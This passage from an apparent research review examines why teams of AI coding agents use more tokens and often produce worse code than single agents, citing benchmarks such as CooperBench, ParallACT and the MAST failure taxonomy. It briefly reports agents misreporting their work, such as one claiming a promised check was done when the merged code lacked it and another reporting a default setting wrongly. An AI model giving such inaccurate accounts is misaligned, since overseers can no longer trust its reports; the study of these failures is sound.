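Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In its product, a lead agent sends subagents to search the web in parallel. The two figures suggest that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, which is within the range of 3 to 10. But people give chats, agents and teams different kinds of work, so this ratio reflects the size of the jobs as well as the extra tokens from using a team.

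Chat is also an unstable baseline for measuring agents' token use. Bai and colleagues found that their coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a set of multi-turn conversations about code, while Anthropic's figure is 4 times. Both figures can be right for their own data, because the multiple depends on how long the chats are and how long the agent runs. Neither figure helps much in predicting the other.

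The extra tokens improved results on research tasks. Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on its internal test. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. Some tokens still went to duplicated work. When the lead gave vague instructions for a question about the semiconductor shortage, two workers ran the same searches on current supply chains while a third investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis. Anthropic considered coding a worse fit for multi-agent systems than research at the time, because most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel.

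The range of 3 to 10 is the only one of the four that compares a team with a single agent on equivalent tasks, so it comes closest to measuring coordination overhead. Anthropic attributes the increase to copying context to several agents, exchanging messages, and summarizing results at each handoff, but does not say how much each contributes. In one experiment, it split a software job among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. This is stronger evidence of communication overhead than any input share, although the article does not give token counts or explain how coordination was distinguished from work.

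The figure of 7 comes from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, which attributes it to each teammate keeping its own context window. According to the same page, token use is roughly proportional to team size. However, users may set up teams for much larger jobs than they give to an ordinary session.

None of these multiples will predict how many tokens a particular job uses. Bai and colleagues found that the same agent's attempts at the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, though the average gap was about twofold. They also asked each agent to inspect the project and estimate its own token use before starting. The estimates were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. A lead agent deciding whether to delegate a subtask would have little better information than such an estimate.

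### Two spending logs

Developers who run many agents have started to publish their own accounts. These are anecdotes from whatever jobs came up, and they can't show how many tokens one agent would have used on the same work. They are useful because they cover long-running systems, which the published experiments mostly leave out.

SoluTerminal (2026), in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, reports its Claude usage for the week of 1 to 8 November, measured in weighted tokens rather than dollars. Turns that began with a message from another agent accounted for 57 percent of usage, and turns that a person started accounted for about 20 percent. SoluTerminal's own agents did the analysis.

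The paper's title claims more than the 57 percent figure supports. A turn includes everything the agent does after it receives the message, so if a lead assigns a useful feature by message, all the work on that feature counts toward the 57 percent. A well-run team of a lead and workers could therefore have a higher figure than a badly run one.

The median turn started by another agent had a context of about 500,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache and $10 per million to store, so when an agent sends a two-line question to a teammate with that much context, the context costs 10 cents to read if it is still cached and $5 to store again if the cached copy has expired. The Claude Code documentation warns that a message from another session starts a new turn in an idle session and sends the idle session's full context, unless the user chooses to hold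 such messages. SoluTerminal's first remedy was a lock, a software marker that only one agent can hold at a time. Its agents now use the lock to claim shared machine capacity instead of asking another agent for it. The company had not yet measured the effect.

The second log, rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (2026), is more extreme. It describes a single prompt that kept Claude Code running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived teammates used 2.34 billion of the tokens, about two thirds, or an average of 106 million each. An earlier post in the same series gives the agent's median run as 79.8 million tokens, 97 percent of them read from the cache, so the long run used about 45 times as many. The run's length probably explains much of the difference. In the Claude Code documentation, Anthropic recommends shutting teammates down when their work is done,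 because each one keeps using tokens until it exits.

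## Why can more agents produce worse code?

A team of agents may write worse code than one agent because agents leave things out when they write to each other, and agents that work at the same time make choices that don't fit together. If the team wrote better code, it might be worth paying for several times as many tokens.

### Messages can only lose information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a short mathematical argument in favor of the single agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a task, *C* the full context that a single agent would have, including its own earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. An agent writes *M* using only *C*, so *M* = *g*(*C*), where *g* is whatever turns the context into a message, such as a worker summarizing its findings. *M* therefore contains no information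 about *Y* that *C* lacked.

The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*C*) is the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*)

In the CSV example, suppose the report's dates are equally likely to be day-first or month-first, and opening the code shows which. An agent that has opened the code then has one bit of information about the date format in its context. If the coder's message to the tester omits the format, it carries zero bits about it and the tester guesses right half the time. If the message gives the format but is wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits and the tester is right 90 percent of the time. A message that is always correct carries the full bit, so the team loses no information.

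Tran and Kiela then use the inequality to derive a bound on errors. An agent that has *C* can use any rule for getting an answer from *M*, because it can write the same message itself and then apply the rule. The lowest error rate achievable from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

### A test with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on two sets of general-knowledge questions that require chaining several facts, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. Neither set involves code or tools. They ran four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and gave each system the same limit on reasoning tokens.

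The team closest to a single agent was sequential: a planner split the question into steps, a worker handled each step, and an aggregator read the workers' outputs and answered. In the other teams, two agents debated, four took different roles, several answered independently and a judge chose among their answers, or workers solved subtasks in parallel. The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

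| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles | Judge picks an answer | Parallel subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% | 39.6% |
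| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 39.9% |

The single agent has the highest average score at every thinking-token limit from 500 up. Its lead over the best team is 3 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000. At 10,000, the systems no longer do equal amounts of thinking, because the single agent stops well short of the limit. With Qwen3 on FRAMES at the highest limit, the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens and scored 26.3 percent, while the team with roles used about 4,850 and scored 27.1 percent.

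Most of the teams outperformed single agents when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which Tran and Kiela attribute to the models having no room for useful reasoning. Uneven token use probably contributed too, since Gemini's limit is not strict. On MuSiQue at that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 84 thinking tokens as a single agent and 320 as a sequential team.

Debate clearly beat the plain single agent in one case, scoring 47.0 percent to 41.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens. A single agent prompted to weigh several readings of the question before answering scored 45.5 percent, within the margin of error of the debate. In that case, the finding that one agent matches or beats every team depends on the better prompt. With Gemini 3 Pro and no limit on thinking, the single agent and the sequential team practically tied, at 49.1 and 48.9 percent.

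The errors only partly fit the theory. At the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions right as a single agent but wrong as a sequential team, and 72 right as a team but wrong as a single agent. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer, which is consistent with losing information in a handoff. In the other 101, the right answer never appeared. Tran and Kiela describe those teams as exploring too widely and drifting from the question.

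### Where the argument stops

The inequality implies that an ideal reader does at least as well with the full context as with a message drawn from it. But language models miss relevant details in long or cluttered contexts, so a model can do better with a short, well-chosen message than with a long history.

Tran and Kiela looked for that crossover by testing Qwen3 on MuSiQue. They let the model reason for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the reasoning, and had it answer from the damaged text.

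| Damage to the reasoning text | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced at random | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team outperformed the single agent only under the heaviest masking and random replacement, mainly because the single agent got worse while the team performed about the same. Coding agents don't have to work from notes in which 70 percent of the words are random. The single agent kept its lead when the noise was irrelevant sentences, which are closer to the dead ends and long test logs of a real session. But thirty sentences are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of tokens a coding agent can accumulate, so the experiment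 doesn't show how long a session has to run before a fresh agent with a summary does better.

A project may also have more code than one agent's context window can hold. The agent must then open files selectively and compact its history, and the compacted history is itself a message computed from *C*. The choice is therefore between two lossy summaries, and the theorem doesn't show which is better.

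Tools also limit this argument, and Tran and Kiela leave them out of their study. A worker that runs a test learns something that was in nobody's context, so its report is no longer a function of *C*. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a related theorem in which a central decision maker does at least as well as any network of agents if no new signals arrive from outside. However, a single agent could run the same test, and the inequality applies again once *C* includes everything the team collected. A team gains from tools when one agent lacks the time or the room in its context to collect all the information.

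For programming, the most serious gap is that mutual information doesn't measure effort. A project's source code and requirements usually determine whether it has a bug, so in the theorem's terms an agent that has opened every file has no uncertainty left, even though it still has to find the bug. A second agent reading the same files can find it without adding any information in the technical sense.

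In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), a team gains when dropping redundant context helps more than losing information in handoffs hurts. The gains shrink or reverse with stronger models, which can already pick out what they need from a cluttered context. If this holds for code, there is less reason to split a job just to keep each context short as models improve.

### Two agents with half the facts each

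In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how having to rely on messages affects agents' performance. They built 32 kinds of puzzle involving routes, relations between things, and assignments under constraints, all easy for one agent that has every fact. They then gave two agents half of the facts each, let them exchange up to 50 messages, and subtracted the pair's score from the score of a single agent with all the facts. They ran each combination 50 times on 11 models.

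The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score. Stronger models lost less, though the best still lost some. Sun and colleagues found four recurring faults in the failed runs: an agent stated a fact that neither half contained, didn't ask its partner for a fact it needed, proposed an answer without first combining the two halves, or accepted its partner's answer without recomputing it.

Either agent could have copied its whole half into the first message. The pairs failed because of what they didn't ask, combine or check. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a similar result on synthetic tasks, where models had trouble using complete messages. When Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt, one for each fault, the pairs recovered about 38 percent of the loss, plus or minus 14 points. Their tasks were puzzles for two agents, and they say they have yet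 to test paired code editing. Other researchers have run such experiments with coding agents, which the next section covers.

### Decisions that no message carries

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made the best-known case against having teams of agents write code. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a team asked to clone Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent gets the moving background and pipes, and another the bird. The first misreads its assignment and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

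Yan argues that giving both workers the original request may not be enough. A real request usually comes out of a longer conversation in which the lead has already opened files and decided how to split the job, and any of those details can change what the subtask means. So Yan's first principle is to share full histories, not just individual messages.

Even when two workers have the lead's whole history, they may still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles if they can't follow each other's progress. Yan's second principle explains why: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". An agent that writes a function also decides how to name things, which errors to handle and what format the data takes, usually without saying so. jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), a set of notes on Cognition's reasoning, lists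 the typical results as clashing styles, mismatched interfaces between parts of the program, and duplicated code.

Suppose, extending the CSV example, that one worker writes the export and another writes an import that loads the file back in. The exporter writes dates day-first, and the importer assumes month-first. Each worker's own tests pass, and their edits merge without a conflict because they touch different files. The program then loads 3 April as 4 March without an error, and fails only on dates such as 25 April, because there is no 25th month.

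This problem differs from the one in Tran and Kiela's argument, where a message omits something its writer knew. Neither worker had chosen a date format when the lead wrote the assignments, so even a complete summary of the lead's context could not have included one. The lead can specify the format in advance if it foresees the question. Otherwise, the workers have to see each other's choices as they make them.

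Continuous sharing is expensive. In the earlier example of four agents taking ten steps each, if every agent receives the full text of every other agent's steps, each history grows by 4,000 tokens a step. The team then reads 1,120,000 tokens, nearly as many as the single agent's 1,180,000. It also has 184,000 tokens that are new to the cache, compared with 49,000 for the single agent, and new tokens cost more than cached ones.

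Yan recommends a single agent with one continuous context for most work. For jobs that outgrow the context window, a separate model can compress the history into key decisions and events, though Yan says this is hard to get right. Yan also points out that in June 2025, Claude Code's subagents answered questions and generally wrote no code. This kept their investigation out of the main agent's history, and their answers couldn't conflict with anyone's edits.

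The argument is based on a company's experience and an invented example, with no measurements. It applies most strongly to agents that write interdependent code in parallel. Agents that take turns on the same files can avoid these clashes because each can read what the last one did.

### What Cognition has changed since

By 2026 Cognition was itself selling teams of agents. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced a coordinator that splits a large job, assigns the parts to other Devins working in parallel on separate virtual machines, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Cognition's reason was that in one long session, context accumulates, focus degrades and each subtask suffers, a weakness that Tran and Kiela allow for.

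A month later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) revised the earlier advice without withdrawing it. Yan still considers parallel writers fragile and calls networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction". In the arrangements that work, one agent writes while others advise or criticize.

In one setup, a second agent reviews Devin's code in a loop. According to Yan, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes) that Devin writes, and about 58 percent of those are severe. The loop works best when the reviewer starts with none of the coder's context, which is the reverse of the 2025 principle that agents should share context. Yan argues that a coder loses important details in the long history it builds up over hours of work, while a reviewer that sees only the changes has a short context and questions instructions the coder took for granted.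 The coder then uses its fuller knowledge of the request to decide which of the reported bugs matter. Yan doesn't give a false alarm rate or any figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context.

In a second arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Yan found that giving the stronger model the whole history works better than giving it a selection, because the weaker model doesn't know what to select. Cognition's small model, SWE-1.5, was too weak to know when to ask for help. The arrangement worked better when both models were strong, as when Claude and GPT consulted each other.

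The managed Devins fit the one-writer rule less well, since each of them writes code. Yan reports that getting them to produce coherent work took more effort than expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew and assumed that workers shared their knowledge. By default, workers didn't pass on discoveries their teammates needed. Yan attributes this last fault to models not having been trained in settings where such communication mattered.

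Cognition's funding announcement, *Do it all with Devin* (2026), describes engineers delegating work to "swarms of agents". Shao's *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (2026) reports that the new product can oversee software projects for days or weeks. Both claims are consistent with Yan's advice as long as the agents work on separate jobs or under a manager.

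### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cognition's account comes from a single company's products. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines traces, which are complete logs of what the agents wrote and did, from many teams. The traces come from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and cover coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

Expert annotators worked through 150 of these traces without a fixed list of failures, noted what went wrong, and sorted their notes into categories. Several annotators then labeled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions until their labels largely matched. They reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups. OpenAI's o1 model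 then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77 on the same scale.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
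| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

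Withheld information accounts for a small share of failures. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone app had the username format required for logins but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it and kept trying the wrong username, so the task failed.

The name of the second group makes communication look like a bigger cause than it was. Restarted conversations, unasked questions, withheld information and ignored input make up less than 12 percent of failures. A single agent can also drift from its task, act against its own reasoning, repeat steps or check its work badly. Cemri and colleagues labeled only failures by teams of agents, so we can't tell from the shares how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

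However, MAST probably undercounts the clashes that Yan describes. It has no category for two agents making incompatible choices, and the agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT mostly take turns. Annotators working from logs also can't label choices that agents never state. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that keep private information and work for different people, and finds failures with no counterpart in MAST, such as agents not discovering a teammate's useful ability.

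The shares also measure how common a failure is, not how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations and found that incorrect checking best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent, so a run can succeed despite a wrong check. Wrong checks may do so much harm because checking is the last chance to catch other agents' mistakes. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that errors spread furthest in teams where nobody checks the workers.

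Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev. The original system succeeded on 25.0 percent of a set of small programs. Stricter role descriptions, which let only the senior agent end a conversation, raised this to 34.4 percent. A workflow change, which kept the agents revising until the one playing chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, raised it to 40.6 percent. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so a few programs either way would change the comparison. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, ChatDev already scored 89.6 percent, and the same two changes raised this to 90.3 and 91.5 percent. Even with the new workflow, ChatDev failed on most of the small programs, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that reliable teams will need deeper design changes than better prompts.

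## How well do coding agents coordinate by sending each other messages?

The two agents in Sun and colleagues' puzzles only had to agree on an answer, but coding agents also have to produce edits that fit together in one program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of agents do this when each works in its own copy of a project and they can coordinate only by sending messages.

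### Two agents with one feature each

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each gets a description of one new feature without seeing the other's. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. The two features are always compatible, because every group of features has a joint solution. But in 77 percent of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have to plan around each other's edits.

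Each agent can take up to 100 actions. It can send a message at any time, and the harness adds the message to the other agent's next prompt. When both agents finish, a script merges their edits and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The baseline is a single agent that implements both features.

The script first tries to merge the two agents' work with Git. If the result fails, it tries a merge that keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the single-agent figures calculated from the counts of solved tasks.

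| Model | One agent, both features | Pair without messages, Git merge only | Pair with messages, Git merge only | Pair without messages, all three attempts | Pair with messages, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
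| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Khatua and colleagues report a success rate of about 25 percent for pairs of agents using the two strongest models, about half of what one agent achieves. The version presented at the COLM conference in October 2026 adds two comparisons that make difficult code a less likely explanation for the gap. Pairs using the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers completed nine in ten tasks, compared with three in ten for agents.

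A small extra experiment tested larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of that drop is probably because a larger team presumably has more features to get right. If every feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57 percent of the time and four agents 47 percent. The observed rates are lower, so the extra agents also seem to have made coordination worse.

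### Fewer merge conflicts, no more successes

Agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, split about evenly among plans, questions and status updates. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but didn't significantly change any model's final success rate.

In the table, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9 to 20.4 percent when only a Git merge was used. After the other two merge attempts, pairs with and without messaging both reached 27.9 percent. So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that an inexpensive automatic step could fix anyway. In a project that relies on Git alone, the messages would have helped the two strongest models.

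Some ways of communicating were associated with fewer merge conflicts. When an agent's first turn included a plan, 29.4 percent of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5 percent of runs without one. Runs without conflicts also had a higher ratio of plans to questions and more exact line numbers. These are correlations, and agents that ask many questions may already be having problems.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are fairly good at agreeing on where to edit but poor at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend the same function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. The function groups a list of items by an attribute, such as users by city. One agent was adding a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, which had to be off by default. The other was adding a setting to reverse the order. They exchanged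 ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total, nearly all about line ranges and who would edit first. The second agent included its partner's setting in its own edit to avoid a conflict, then reported the default as on. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

The prompt probably contributed to this. It instructs both agents to prevent any merge conflicts and to give exact file paths and line numbers, but it has no instruction to agree on default values or on how the features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues found that rewording the prompt gave only marginal improvements, but the rewording they describe also mostly concerned avoiding overlapping edits.

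### Three ways for a pair to fail

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups.

The most common coordination failure, at 42 percent, was an expectation failure, in which one agent explains what it is doing and the other works as if it weren't. In one run, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where it would insert the related code. The first agent then wrote its part as if that code would not exist. Agents rarely ignored each other's input in the runs studied for the MAST taxonomy, but most of those teams took turns and could read each other's finished work.

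In 32 percent of the runs, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't discover this because it couldn't open the other agent's copy of the project.

The remaining 26 percent were failures of communication itself. For example, one agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so each continued with its own assumptions.

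*AECP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coding teams, points out that in the first two groups the agents had communicated and then acted inconsistently with what they had said. Those groups account for 74 percent of failures, so clearer or more frequent messages would directly address only about a quarter of failures. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because models learn to distrust claims they can't check, while an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on such claims. They suggest that agents paste the exact function definition into a message so the partner has something concrete to build against.

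### Edits that merge cleanly and fail when run

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between sets of edits. A textual conflict is an ordinary merge conflict, the easiest kind to notice because the version-control software stops and reports it. In a build conflict, the edits merge, but the program fails to compile or pass automatic checks. In a semantic conflict, the program builds, but one set of edits relies on something the other has changed, which can go unnoticed until a test or a user runs into it.

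*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service that stores prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a quick-access copy of recently requested prices, and changes the existing update function so that it clears the old copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each edit is correct for the version of the program its agent had, and the two merge without a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then changes it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100 because the bulk update doesn't clear the cache.

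To test such failures, Xia and colleagues took 12 small helper functions from Django, a Python web framework, and wrote scripts that changed each in three ways: renaming it, adding a required argument, or changing its return type. Meanwhile, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version. In one task, the script renamed phone2numeric, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits, while the agent wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens and then called phone2numeric. The agent's function passed its tests alone but crashed after a clean merge because phone2numeric no longer existed.

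This happened in 105 of 108 runs. The rate is high by design, since the agent had to use the helper and couldn't know about the change. In a second set of 108 runs, the agent received a short message describing the other change, and the combined code worked in 89 of them (82 percent). Some runs with required arguments still failed because the agent edited the helper itself, which caused a merge conflict.

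A single message worked here, while ten messages failed in the Jinja task. Xia and colleagues generated the single message automatically from a finished change, so it was complete and accurate, and the agent had it before writing any code. Only one side had to adapt, because the other was a fixed script. Agents working at the same time usually describe unfinished plans, and Xia and colleagues haven't yet tested such messages.

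### Two developers who don't know about each other

In CooperBench, agents are told that they have a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a different situation, in which two developers separately send their own agents to work on the same project. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks, each combining a request from SWE-bench Pro with a second one written by the researchers or by GPT-5.6 Sol.

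In the 70 complementary tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together, as when one produces a list that the other reads. In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code, and simply stacking the edits fails, but a single implementation can satisfy both. Mediratta and colleagues confirmed that each reference solution passes its own tests, that mechanically combining the two fails, and that a specially written joint solution passes.

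Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by two or three percentage points. They measured cost in tokens weighted by price, relative to a single agent that gets both requests. When two agents worked in parallel, they tried three merging methods and counted a success if any of them produced working code.

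| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| A lead that delegates to two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Taking turns, one turn each | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Taking turns, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
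| In parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Shared message file, free use | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Shared message file, set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Separate inboxes, free use | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| Separate inboxes, set checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each agent also gets the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

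In one variation, Mediratta and colleagues gave each parallel agent the tests for its own request. On the contradictory tasks, each agent's edit passed its own tests 98 percent of the time, but the combined code worked only 38 percent of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98 percent of these tasks.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost over working in parallel, because the second agent starts from the first one's code. Taking turns does give up any time that working in parallel might save. A second round of turns added at least a third to the cost without reliably improving the results. Showing the second agent its partner's edit history doubled the share of handoffs in which an agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines, from 15 to 30 percent. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed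 attempts at their own task.

Telling an agent that a peer existed made no significant difference. Of the four message arrangements, only inboxes with checkpoints were significantly better than unaware agents, and only on the contradictory tasks. On those tasks, a single agent used about 1.6 runs' worth of tokens per success (token use divided by success rate), taking turns used 2.2, and the lead with subagents used 2.7. Unaware parallel agents used 7.3 and the best message arrangement used 7.0, so the higher success rate made up for the tokens used on messages, but the team still used more than four times as many tokens per success as one agent. The gap was much smaller on the complementary tasks, at 1.2 for the single agent, 2.0 without messages and 1.8 with them.

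Mediratta and colleagues also ran all 155 tasks with three open-weight models, each in both Claude Code and Codex. The averages look similar to those with Opus 4.8. On contradictory tasks, a single agent solved 60 percent, parallel agents unaware of each other solved 19 percent, and agents using the best messaging arrangement solved 28 percent. Agents that took turns matched the single agent. A lead agent that delegated solved 46 percent, less than with Opus 4.8. Its reported cost in Codex was 26 to 44 percent of a single agent's, which is implausibly low for three agents. The count may have missed some of the subagents' tokens.

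### One of the contradictory tasks

Ansible, a tool for managing many computers at once, has a short function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. The first request is for stricter rules, so that the function rejects non-English letters and treats True, False and None as reserved words in every version of Python. The second is for an optional setting that allows names with dots, such as foo.bar, as long as each part is a valid name.

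The two agents worked separately. The first replaced the body of the function and left it with one argument. The second kept the old body, added the setting as a second argument, and added a few lines at the top to handle dotted names. Each edit passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict when merging them, and the other two merging methods also failed. Neither version would have met both requests, because the first agent's function can't accept the new setting and the second agent's still accepts the name křížek, which the first request rules out.

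The joint solution is easy for anyone who has both requests. It keeps the second agent's argument and dotted-name lines and applies the first agent's rules to each part. Opus 4.8 wrote this solution as a single agent and in all eight turn-taking arrangements, but failed in every parallel arrangement, even when each agent had the other's request and could send messages.

Agents did better on a task with complementary parts. One agent had to identify a type of network switch, and the other had to list the right software for whatever device the program had identified. Agents that didn't know about each other failed because the second also wrote the identification step, which clashed with the first agent's version. When the agents knew about each other or could exchange messages, their combined code passed.

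### Messages that arrive too late

Both agents sent messages in at least 94 percent of the Opus 4.8 runs with a message channel. Most conversations covered the code the two tasks shared, including 88 percent of contradictory conversations and 76 percent of complementary ones. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only a little over a fifth before making their first edit. More than a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished.

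The harness explains some of this. In ParallACT, an agent has to run a command to check for messages, and agents mainly did so at the start and end of their work. CooperBench put each message into the recipient's next prompt, but success still didn't improve, so faster delivery alone is probably not enough. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that agents work on a scale of seconds, so a warning about an edit comes too late. It recommends deciding in advance who will edit what and in which order to merge.

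On the contradictory tasks, 61 percent of runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19 percent passed. Some pairs agreed on a design but then edited the same function. Others implemented the same design with different variable names, quotation marks or import order, which Git treats as a conflict. In a few runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

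With Opus 4.8, two agents did worse than one on contradictory tasks mostly because neither knew the other's request. Adding the partner's request to the messages raised their success rate to 56 percent, close to the single agent's 62 percent. This helped largely because the agents stopped sharing the work. In 85 percent of these conversations, they made one agent the owner of the contested code, and in 15 percent, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

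*The Specification Gap* (2026) tried to separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by having to coordinate. Pairs of agents wrote parts of the same Python class, with prompts that nudged them toward different data structures. Missing information accounted for a loss of 11 to 15 percentage points. Coordination accounted for another 16 to 20, and this loss remained when both agents had the same information. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both older than Opus 4.8.

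### Do newer models coordinate better?

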